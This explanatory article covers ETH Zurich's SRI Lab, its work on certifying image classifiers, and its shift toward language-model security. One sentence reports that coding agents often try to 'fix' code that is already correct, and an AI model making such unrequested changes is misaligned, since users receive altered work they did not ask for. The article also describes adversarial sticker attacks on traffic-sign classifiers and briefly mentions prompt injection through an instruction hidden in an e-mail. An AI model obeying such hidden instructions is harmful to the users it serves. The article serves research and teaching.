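# ETH Zurich's SRI Lab: from neural network verification to language-model security

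## The SRI Lab and the kinds of evidence it produces

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) is a research group in the Department of Computer Science at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of technology. Martin Vechev, a full professor there, leads it. Vechev grew up in Sofia, took a doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center from 2007 to 2011 before moving to Zurich. He is also a founder of INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute for computer science and artificial intelligence. In a profile for a 2017 conference on programming languages, Vechev called the group by an earlier name, the Software Reliability Lab, and gave his interests as program analysis and related subjects.

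From 2018 the lab became known for proving that image classifiers withstand small changes to their inputs. A project page, the SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, lists eighteen papers from 2018 to 2021, most of them on such proofs. By 2026 the home page of the SRI Lab described work on trustworthy machine learning "with emphasis on large language models". The topics that follow there begin with the control, security, privacy and evaluation of language models and go on to mathematics, coding, watermarks and regulation. "Robustness and fairness certification" comes second from last, just ahead of quantum computing. (ETH has another group with a similar name, the SPY Lab, for Secure and Private AI, which often starts from attacks. The two are separate.)

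### Classifiers, adversarial examples and language models

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes. Each input is a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Two layers of small filters pick out local patterns, and two further layers combine them to produce 43 scores, one per class. The network chooses the class with the highest score. It has roughly 270,000 weights, which are adjusted during training on labelled photographs until the right class usually gets the highest score.

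That procedure shows very little about images that were not in the training set, even ones that look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by a change that people can hardly see. They found the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change often made a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as small but deliberately worst-case, and gave a fast way to compute them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise it. The alteration is usually tiny, but it can be visible, as with stickers on a stop sign.

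A large language model is also a neural network, usually with billions of weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are often parts of words. It outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which expresses how likely that token is to come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the reply token by token. In a sense the model is a classifier with a very long list of classes, but a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 classifications in a row, and there is rarely just one right reply.

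### Certificates

Take one photograph *x* of a stop sign, which the classifier *f* labels correctly. Fix a small number ε and consider every image *x′* in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε. A certificate is a mathematical proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every pixel value } i.$$

In *AI2* (2018), the lab's first paper in this field, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues call the property local robustness. It has to hold for a whole region of images, which contains too many to test one at a time. Even in a modest example, where the 84 brightest pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8 may become brighter, there are more than 10<sup>1154</sup> possible pictures. Their program instead encloses all of them in one geometric shape, computes what the network does to the shape, and checks that everything in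 the resulting shape still gets the label 8.

A certificate proves that a property holds for every input in the region, so even an attacker with unlimited time and full knowledge of the network cannot find a counterexample there.

A certificate applies only to the region it was proved for. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not extend to the next photograph, which needs its own. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a certificate for small changes does not cover a sign with a sticker on it. The region can also be narrower than a summary suggests. Gehr and colleagues proved, for one image of a handwritten 0 and one specially trained network, that the fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fails at any strength up to 0.3. This proof covers every image along a single direction of change, but does not cover other directions.

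A certificate also does not establish that the label is right. A network that outputs "yield" for our stop sign and all its neighbours satisfies the formula. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified.

A certificate can also be wrong because the program that issues it has bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier certifiers for one family of networks were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Many relied on approximate algorithms that do not guarantee a correct bound. Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier and proved its code correct, which reduces how much must be taken on trust but does not eliminate it.

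A network without a certificate may still be robust, because the enclosing shape may contain points that no real image produces, and one of those points may have made the proof fail. Some methods can settle every case, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Attacks

An attack is a search for one exception. Before anyone can search, they have to fix a threat model: a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, assumed a person who cannot touch a car's software but can put stickers on a sign. This person knows the classifier's weights and wants it to label a stop sign as a speed limit. Eykholt and colleagues computed the stickers by looking for the change δ to the sign's surface that minimises

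$$\lambda \,\|M \cdot \delta\| \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,J(f(x + T(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*)\,\big].$$

The mask *M* confines the change to sticker-shaped patches, and the first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term averages over many pictures *x* of the sign from different distances and angles, because a camera in a moving car records a different image each time. *J* is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class *y\**, and *T* turns and scales the stickers to fit each picture.

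One of the two classifiers they attacked was trained on the German collection, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. It labelled the stickered stop sign as Speed Limit 80 from 12 of 15 camera positions. At ten feet, it gave the speed limit a score of 0.98 from straight on but output "stop" from 15 degrees to the side. In video from a car driving up to the sign, the attack succeeded in 87.5 percent of the frames they sampled.

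Any one of those wrong labels refutes the claim that this classifier handles stop signs with stickers on them. A claim of safety has the form "for every input in this set, the system behaves properly", so one exception in the set makes it false. Failing to find an exception doesn't prove the claim, however many attempts are made, because one may lie where nobody looked or where only a cleverer search would find it. The refutation applies only to that set of inputs. A certificate for small changes to a clean photograph is still valid, and a claim about a different system might be too.

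In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four car models from best-selling brands in the United States, using published attacks that included the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Their threat model was harder on the attacker, who could compute the stickers only on publicly available stand-in models and had to rely on the effect carrying over to the cars. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, stand-in model and car, a success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

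This is only partly good news about the cars, because the old stickers worked every time against some functions of some cars. Wang and colleagues traced part of the result to memory. Once these systems detect a sign, they keep it until the car has passed, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. For example, if there were ten such moments, independent of one another, and the attack worked 90 percent of the time at each, it would hide the sign throughout with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. But an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that does not exist needs to succeed only once, because the same memory then preserves the mistake. The 28 failures to hide a sign don't reveal this weakness.

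Certificates and attacks are more informative together than alone. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the notion of true robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which a network is both correct and robust within the region. This share usually can't be computed exactly for a large network, but certificates give a lower bound and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 90 out of 100 photographs of signs correctly, 60 of those 90 have certificates, and attacks within the same region break another 15. The true robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75%. The 15 correctly classified photographs that are neither certified nor broken may need a tighter proof or a better attack, and it isn't possible to know in advance which.

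### Evaluations

An evaluation measures how often a system fails on a sample of cases. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked had scored 95.7 percent on its test set. On 181 photographs of stop signs that they took themselves, it made one mistake, a score of 99.4 percent. Even if the photographs count as independent draws, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.01 to 3 percent, and a larger sample would narrow it.

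However, a larger sample of the same kind would not show how the network handles the stickers. The 99.4 percent and the 87.5 percent are both correct for the same network, but the first is a rate for clean signs and the second is for a sign altered by someone with full knowledge of the weights. An evaluation supports conclusions about cases that resemble its sample, and an attacker looks for cases that do not. Evaluation can still answer questions that the other two kinds of evidence cannot, such as which of two classifiers makes fewer mistakes on an ordinary drive, or whether a weakness is rare enough to tolerate. It also works on a system whose internals are secret, as the cars' were.

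In practice, attacks and evaluations overlap. Wang and colleagues evaluated attacks by counting successes over 30 combinations, and learned how often a known method works on real products. Most attack papers include a similar count, because a single broken example is enough to refute a claim but leaves readers wondering how much it matters.

### The question

Attacks and evaluations transfer fairly easily to language models. Attackers use text instead of stickers, such as an instruction hidden in an e-mail that a model reads on a user's behalf. Evaluations use a set of tasks as the sample. In March 2026 the SRI Lab reported that, more than half the time, coding agents (language models that edit software through tools) try to "fix" code that is already correct. Certificates are harder to transfer. Adding ε to a pixel is a well-defined small change, but one extra "not" can reverse the meaning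 of a sentence, and it is much less clear which texts should count as neighbours or what a proof about them should establish.

The lab's teaching has changed along with its research. The syllabus it published in 2022 for its course on trustworthy machine learning had three parts, on robustness, privacy and fairness. Certification took up a large share, fairness was taught "with guarantees", and language models had no unit of their own. In the autumn 2025 syllabus, four of the thirteen sessions still cover certification and related methods, but the part on fairness is gone. Four of the seven sessions from late October onwards are about language models, covering attacks, privacy, watermarks and evaluation.

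When Vechev won a European grant for certified AI, he told The Recursive, a technology news site, that he wanted to build systems people could trust "with suitable mathematical guarantees". His group, known for certificates, came to produce mostly attacks and evaluations, though it never stopped working on certification. Its members may have found the new problems more interesting, they may have been drawn by money and careers, or they may have come to doubt that formal guarantees would ever reach the systems people use. More than one of these explanations could be true.

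## How the lab certified image classifiers, and the limits it found

Members of the lab developed several of the strongest methods for certifying image classifiers. They also measured the methods' drawbacks and proved limits on what they can do. If they came to doubt formal guarantees, much of the evidence came from their own research. Most of this work concerns interval bound propagation (IBP), a technique simple enough to carry out by hand.

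### Intervals by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each of which may lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. It has two neurons and adds up their values:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

ReLU turns a negative number into zero and leaves any other number unchanged. At least one of the two neurons is therefore always zero, and *y* is the distance between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. This distance reaches its maximum of 0.2 when the inputs are at opposite ends of their range.

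Suppose we want to prove that *y* always stays below 0.3. IBP replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound and works forward through the network. The smallest possible value of *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, and the largest is 0.2. The same bounds hold for *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>. Applying ReLU to the bounds gives the interval [0, 0.2] for both *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, and adding the two intervals gives [0, 0.4] for *y*. Since 0.4 is above 0.3, the proof fails, although the claim is true.

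For *y* to reach 0.4, both neurons would have to equal 0.2 at once, but one of them is always zero. IBP can't rule out 0.4 because it computes a separate interval for each neuron. These intervals can be too wide, but they always contain the true values, so whatever IBP proves is correct.

Real layers work the same way with more numbers. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, describe each interval by its centre *c* and its radius *r*. A layer with weights *W* and offsets *b* turns these into

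$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |*W*| contains the weights without their signs. ReLU then acts on the two ends separately. At the last layer, the program computes an upper bound on *y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>t</sub>*, the score of each wrong class *i* minus the score of the right class *t*. If all these bounds are negative, the right class wins everywhere in the region and the image gets its certificate. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of weights widen the intervals by a factor of between 10 and 100. Some of that widening is genuine, but the spurious part accumulates from layer to layer.

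Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs. The triangle relaxation encloses the graph of ReLU in the smallest possible triangle. When *v* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the upper side of that triangle is the line 0.5*v* + 0.1. So *h*<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.5(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + 0.1 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.5(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + 0.1. When we add the two bounds, the inputs cancel and 0.2 remains, which proves the claim. DeepPoly, a relaxation the lab published in 2019, keeps only one line above each neuron and one below, and it gives the same upper bound here. These methods take more computation than intervals. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points out that with triangles, the number of lines per neuron can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

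Branch-and-bound recovers precision by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>, then *h*<sub>2</sub> is zero and plain intervals give *y* ≤ 0.2. The opposite case is just as easy, so two short proofs replace the one that failed. However, *n* neurons that could be on or off may require 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, so researchers set a time limit for each image. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image and needed 1,585 hours to verify a small set of networks trained with one method on one dataset of small images. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and did not change their comparison.

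### Certified training

Even the best verifiers can certify little on a network that was not trained for certification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives an example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. The perturbation size ε was 2/255, so each colour value could change by up to two of its 255 steps. A network trained to resist attacks still classified 73 percent of the test pictures correctly under a set of strong attacks, but branch-and-bound, with up to ten minutes per picture, could certify only 1.2 percent of the first 500. On this evidence, the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anything between 1 and 73 percent.

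Certified training changes the network so that the proofs become easier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{\,y_i - y_t}\Big),$$

which is small when the right class scores well above the others. For robustness, one would like to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the region around each picture, but computing it exactly is intractable. Adversarial training runs an attack, takes the worst point it finds and uses the loss there, which may be too low. Certified training instead puts the upper bounds from IBP in place of the differences *y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>t</sub>*. The resulting loss may be too high but is never too low.

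In the small network, let *y* be the score of the wrong class, and let the right class always score 0.3. The loss is about 0.55 when both inputs are zero and 0.64 at the worst real input, where *y* is 0.2. IBP's upper bound on *y* is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.74. Training changes the weights to lower this last loss, even though no input produces it. One way is to multiply the weights on the inputs by 0.7, which lowers the upper bound on *y* to 0.28, below the right class's score, so certification succeeds. But the network then also responds less to a difference between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and in a photograph such a difference may distinguish a cat from a dog.

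The loss of accuracy is large. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network in many ways. After ordinary training, it classified 91.27 percent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly (its natural accuracy). After IBP training at ε = 2/255, natural accuracy was 67.49 percent and certified accuracy was 55.99 percent. At ε = 8/255, they were 48.51 and 35.28 percent.

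The lab's best-known answer is SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training*. SABR runs an attack to find a high-loss point in the region. It then draws a much smaller box around that point, shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the region, and propagates only this box. Smaller boxes accumulate much less error, so training constrains the weights less. The loss is no longer an upper bound, since the worst point may lie outside the small box. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the whole region after training.

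On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's published figures were 79.24 percent natural accuracy and 62.84 percent certified accuracy, each about ten points or more above IBP's published figures. At 8/255, SABR's figures were 52.38 and 35.13 percent. IBP already had 34.97 percent certified accuracy there, so nearly all of SABR's gain was in natural accuracy.

In 2023, the lab followed with TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. IBP overestimates the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. By itself, TAPS reached 75.09 percent natural and 61.56 percent certified accuracy at 2/255, slightly below SABR. STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes, reached 79.76 and 62.98 percent.

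### How much of the progress was real

Such comparisons are only fair if everyone trains and verifies in the same way. Mao and colleagues found that earlier papers had used different verifiers and time budgets, and had tuned their settings too little. Some code also mishandled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch of pictures. Mao and colleagues put all the methods into one library and tuned them systematically. Almost every method improved, including the old ones, so the newer ones lost part of their lead. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, the best recent method had seemed to reduce the share of uncertified digits by 8.15 percent relative to IBP. After retuning, the reduction was 2.48 percent.

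The methods also failed on the same pictures. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained with a different method, on 10,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3. For 452 of the digits, none of the six networks was certified. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been close to zero. Some pictures seem to be hard for every variant of this approach.

By 2026 the leading results came from other groups. Many build on MTL-IBP, a method from outside the lab whose loss is a weighted sum of an attack loss and an IBP loss. Kaulen and colleagues searched much more widely for good settings of the existing methods. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which trains a network partly on the IBP loss and partly to imitate a second, adversarially trained network. The table gives natural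 accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Training method | Figures from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mao and colleagues | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
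| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, so even with ordinary training, networks classify fewer than half of the images correctly. Certified accuracy has improved substantially on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In 2021, the published certified accuracy of IBP was 17.87 percent on TinyImageNet and 52.85 percent on CIFAR-10, and the best figures in the table are more than twelve points higher on both.

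In the 8/255 column, however, AD-CERT is less than one point above the 34.97 percent that IBP had reached by 2021. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned plain IBP and got 35.35 percent, about half a point below AD-CERT. They disregard differences of up to half a point because repeated training runs of the same method can vary by that much. They conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled.

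All these figures may also somewhat overstate performance. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set, and Kaulen's team did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were nearly always worse.

Not every kind of network has stalled. SortNet, an older design without ReLU, limits how much any output can change when the input changes. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 40.39 percent at 8/255, well above every result in the table. But it reaches only 56.94 percent at 2/255, so it is not a general solution.

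Accuracy remains low on larger datasets. De Palma trained networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The best network had 28.62 percent natural accuracy and 14.12 percent certified accuracy at ε = 1/255, the smallest perturbation in any of these experiments.

### ImageNet and randomized smoothing

The lab did reach full-size ImageNet pictures, with a weaker kind of certificate. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Then the vote cannot change for any picture within distance

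$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.98, the radius is about 1.03. No intervals pass through the network, so its size matters only because each run costs time. In exchange, the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty, since a program can only estimate *p* from a sample of copies. The network also has to classify noisy pictures, which usually costs accuracy on clean ones.

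The distance here is Euclidean (ℓ<sub>2</sub>), the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a three-colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 would move each value by less than one of the 255 steps between 0 and 1 if spread evenly, but it could also move a single value from 0 to 1. Certified accuracies for this kind of region are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

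*Robust and Accurate* (2022) introduced ACES, which combines a smoothed classifier with an ordinary, more accurate one. For each picture, a selection step chooses between the two by measuring the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the prediction is clear-cut. The choice also needs a certificate, because otherwise an attacker could alter a picture just enough to send it to the unprotected classifier. On ImageNet, ACES achieved 80.0 percent natural accuracy and 28.2 percent certified accuracy at an ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius of 1.0, so roughly 52 of every 100 pictures got the right label without a guarantee at that radius.

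Comparisons between smoothed classifiers can also be misleading. A common measure is the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified picture as zero. A useless classifier that labels every picture "cat" is right for one CIFAR-10 picture in ten, and on those pictures every vote is unanimous. With 100,000 noisy copies and an allowed error probability of 0.1 percent, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 3.8σ. If σ is 1, the average over all pictures is 0.38. A classifier that certifies half of all pictures at a radius of 0.7 averages only 0.35. More noise or more copies would raise the useless classifier's average further. Because the radius grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, extreme confidence on easy pictures can raise the average and hide failures on hard ones. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons in papers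 on smoothing are also unfair, because the papers differ in network design, training and noise.

### What intervals cannot prove

The stall might reflect poor training or have a mathematical cause. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found such a cause in a problem with three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive one. Mirman and colleagues showed that interval analysis cannot prove that a ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, gives outputs with the right sign around each point at every radius below 1.

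The regions around neighbouring points nearly touch at −1 and at 1, where the sign has to change. Since the network is continuous, its output at both places must be exactly 0. By the central theorem, if a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, then there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs for which the interval analysis includes that output. So there is an interval [*a*, *b*], with both ends strictly between −1 and 1, for which the computed range includes 0. This contradicts a proof for the middle point, which requires the computed range to be strictly positive on every such interval. A network with one hidden layer can give the right sign on all these regions, but interval analysis can't prove that it does.

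The theorem depends on regions that meet at a point. Mirman and colleagues drop this condition for networks with one hidden layer. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the network to output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α of at most 1, no such network allows an interval proof for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more. With α = 0.5, the proof is impossible for nine points, even though gaps of width 1 separate the regions.

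Mirman and colleagues presented these results as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That claim may be too strong given the assumptions, and the group's earlier work provides a good reason for caution.

Photographs of different classes normally differ by much more than a few colour steps, so the regions around them do not touch, and practical networks have more than one hidden layer. An earlier theorem by the same three people gives a more favourable result for this case. As Baader and colleagues summarise it, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set and any chosen tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance. If the regions are separate, some continuous function has the right sign on all of them, so a network with interval proofs also exists. However, that network may be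 enormous, and training may never find it.

Baader and colleagues then asked whether tighter relaxations avoid the limits of intervals. They considered functions made of straight pieces without jumps, and called an analysis precise if the computed output range equals the true range for every possible input box. For functions of one input, intervals can be precise if the function only rises or only falls, but not for every convex function. One counterexample is the absolute value, which our small network computes from *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. The tighter methods, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, can be precise for all convex functions of one input.

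With two or more inputs, this advantage runs out. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes the larger of two numbers in such a way that the triangle relaxation is precise. The usual network for this is

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2, because it adds the largest *x*<sub>2</sub> to the largest value of the ReLU. The triangle relaxation gives (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. Other networks for the same function may give tighter bounds on this box, but none gives exact bounds on every box. The result applies to every relaxation that treats one neuron at a time, since the triangle is the tightest of these.

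A classifier only needs bounds tight enough to show that the correct class scores highest around the images that matter, which is a weaker requirement than exact bounds on every box. The theorem therefore leaves room for better certified networks, but it rules out making single-neuron analysis exact in general by designing a better network.

### The paradox of certified training

For years, the crude intervals of IBP gave the best training results, which was surprising because tighter relaxations overestimate the loss by less. Jovanović, Balunović, Baader and Vechev investigated why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). According to Baader and colleagues, the paper identified two properties that matter besides tightness. The loss should change continuously with the weights, and it should not be too sensitive to small changes in them. Of the relaxations in the study, only intervals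 had both.

In DeepPoly, a bound can jump because the lower line for a ReLU has slope 0 or 1, depending on the bounds of the neuron's input. Under the usual rule, an input range of [−0.200, 0.201] leads to slope 1 and a lower bound of −0.200, while a range of [−0.201, 0.200] leads to slope 0 and a lower bound of 0. A tiny change in the weights can thus shift the bound by 0.2. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which doesn't reflect such jumps.

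More recent measurements make the paradox look less general. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and tighter linear bounds for the final output. After careful tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, it reached 60.94 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, compared with 55.99 percent for IBP. At 8/255, IBP did slightly better, with 35.35 percent compared with 34.41 percent for CROWN-IBP. Keeping the tighter bounds in use until the end of training worked best at the smaller radius, while switching almost entirely to intervals was essential at the larger one.

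The lab responded directly to the paradox by smoothing the loss, an approach Balauca, Müller and colleagues set out in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025). Averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights turns a sudden step into a slope that training can follow. This should help if the trouble comes from jumps in the loss rather than from the tight bounds themselves. Baader and colleagues gave some reason to try it when they showed that, for convex functions of one input, the triangle relaxation admits exponentially more suitable networks than DeepPoly.

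Multi-neuron relaxations address the other obstacle, the limit on what single-neuron analysis can express. They enclose the joint behaviour of several neurons in one convex shape, so they can represent a constraint on the neurons together, such as *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0.2 in our small network. Baader and colleagues proved that, with one input and a single layer, these relaxations can precisely analyse every function made of straight pieces. Their impossibility result for several inputs does not cover multi-neuron relaxations, which they recommended studying further.

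Neither reply has yet replaced intervals in training. Mao and colleagues knew of the smoothing work and still judged the box the most effective relaxation for training, and the strongest ReLU networks of 2026 all use IBP in their loss. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the field adopt the more modest aim of training networks that a verifier can check with little compute. Longer time limits add few certificates and restrict the research to groups with large computing clusters.

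## The change of subject in the publication record

In 2022 Vechev published ten papers on certification and none on language models. In 2024 he published two on certification and fourteen on language models. These counts come from sorting by subject the titles listed on *Martin T. Vechev*, his page in dblp, an online computer science bibliography.

### Papers by subject

The count includes conference papers and journal articles, by year of publication. It excludes workshop papers, software releases and preprints, which authors post online, usually before a conference or journal accepts them. Each paper appears under one main subject. "Certification" covers proofs about how a neural network behaves, training that makes such proofs easier, and theory about what these proofs can achieve. "Language models" includes models that write code and models that also accept images. "Other" includes quantum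 computing, program analysis, computer networks and attacks on other kinds of models.

| Year | All papers | Certification | Language models | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| 2019 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2021 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2022 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 2023 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2024 | 23 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 2025 | at least 18 | at least 3 | at least 13 | at least 2 |
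| 2026, incomplete | at least 11 | unknown | at least 4 | unknown |

The last two rows need sources besides dblp. In March 2026, dblp had no papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the three largest machine-learning conferences. The 2025 row includes one such paper, found on INSAIT's profile page *Stefan Balauca*, about MixAT, a method of adversarial training for language models. Other NeurIPS 2025 papers may be missing.

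For 2026, the SRI Lab announced eight papers at ICLR and listed three at ICML. All three ICML papers evaluate language models. One of the ICLR papers, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025), presents a watermark for models that can generate tokens in any order. The announcement did not name the eight papers, so some of the others may be about certification.

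Between 2022 and 2024, the yearly total rose by four papers, while the number on certification fell by eight and the number on other subjects fell by two. So language models mostly replaced certification, while quantum computing and the other subjects stayed fairly steady until 2025.

Some papers could go in a different column. Four of the papers under certification give fairness guarantees, and without them the certification figure for 2022 would be eight. TFix (2021) repairs code with a text-to-text transformer, and LAMP (2022) uses a language model to help recover private text. Both are under "other" because their main subjects are bugs and privacy. If they were counted as language-model papers, the first such paper would date from 2021, but there would still be only one in 2021 and one in 2022. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) is under certification, although most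 large language models are transformers. None of these changes would affect the contrast between 2022 and 2024.

More seriously, the count treats all papers as equal. A one-page commentary from 2023 counts as much as PRIMA, a 33-page paper from 2022 on multi-neuron relaxations. COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the European Union's AI Act, is not counted because dblp listed it only as a preprint. The list also covers Vechev's papers rather than the lab's, so it includes work with colleagues at INSAIT and omits a 2025 certification paper that Mark Müller, a former doctoral student, wrote without Vechev. The table therefore measures output, but it is a poor guide to effort or importance and can't show anyone's motives.

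### Dating the turn

Publication years lag behind the work. Vechev and his co-authors had posted eight of the ten certification papers of 2022 as preprints by the end of 2021. Preprints are a better guide to timing, and the same sorting gives these figures:

| Year | All preprints | Certification | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 2021 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 2022 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
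| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 30 | 4 | 21 |
| 2025 | 25 | 1 | 20 |

By this measure, certification peaked in 2021 and fell by half in 2022. The first preprint on language models appeared only in December 2022, so language models can hardly explain that first drop. Certification seems to have been declining already, although the numbers are small and would change if a few projects had finished some months earlier or later.

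Attacks on privacy replaced some of the certification work. Three of the lab's 2022 preprints are about recovering people's data from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The lab had carried out attacks before then, and it later used this skill on language models. In 2018 it published DP-Finder, which searches for violations of differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals in a dataset. The only two preprints of 2021 that were not about certification were also about attacks. One was on recovering training data, and the other was on automatically finding ways to break published defences against adversarial examples.

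A preprint of December 2022 introduced LMQL, a programming language for controlling what a language model writes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November. Designing, building and testing a programming language takes longer than a couple of weeks, so Luca Beurer-Kellner, Marc Fischer and Vechev must have started before the release.

The rest of the lab followed later. From January to September 2023, two of nine preprints were about language models and three were about certification. From October 2023 to February 2024, eight of eleven were about language models and one was about certification. Most of the change therefore came about a year after ChatGPT's release, which cannot explain the first project but may well explain the scale of the later work.

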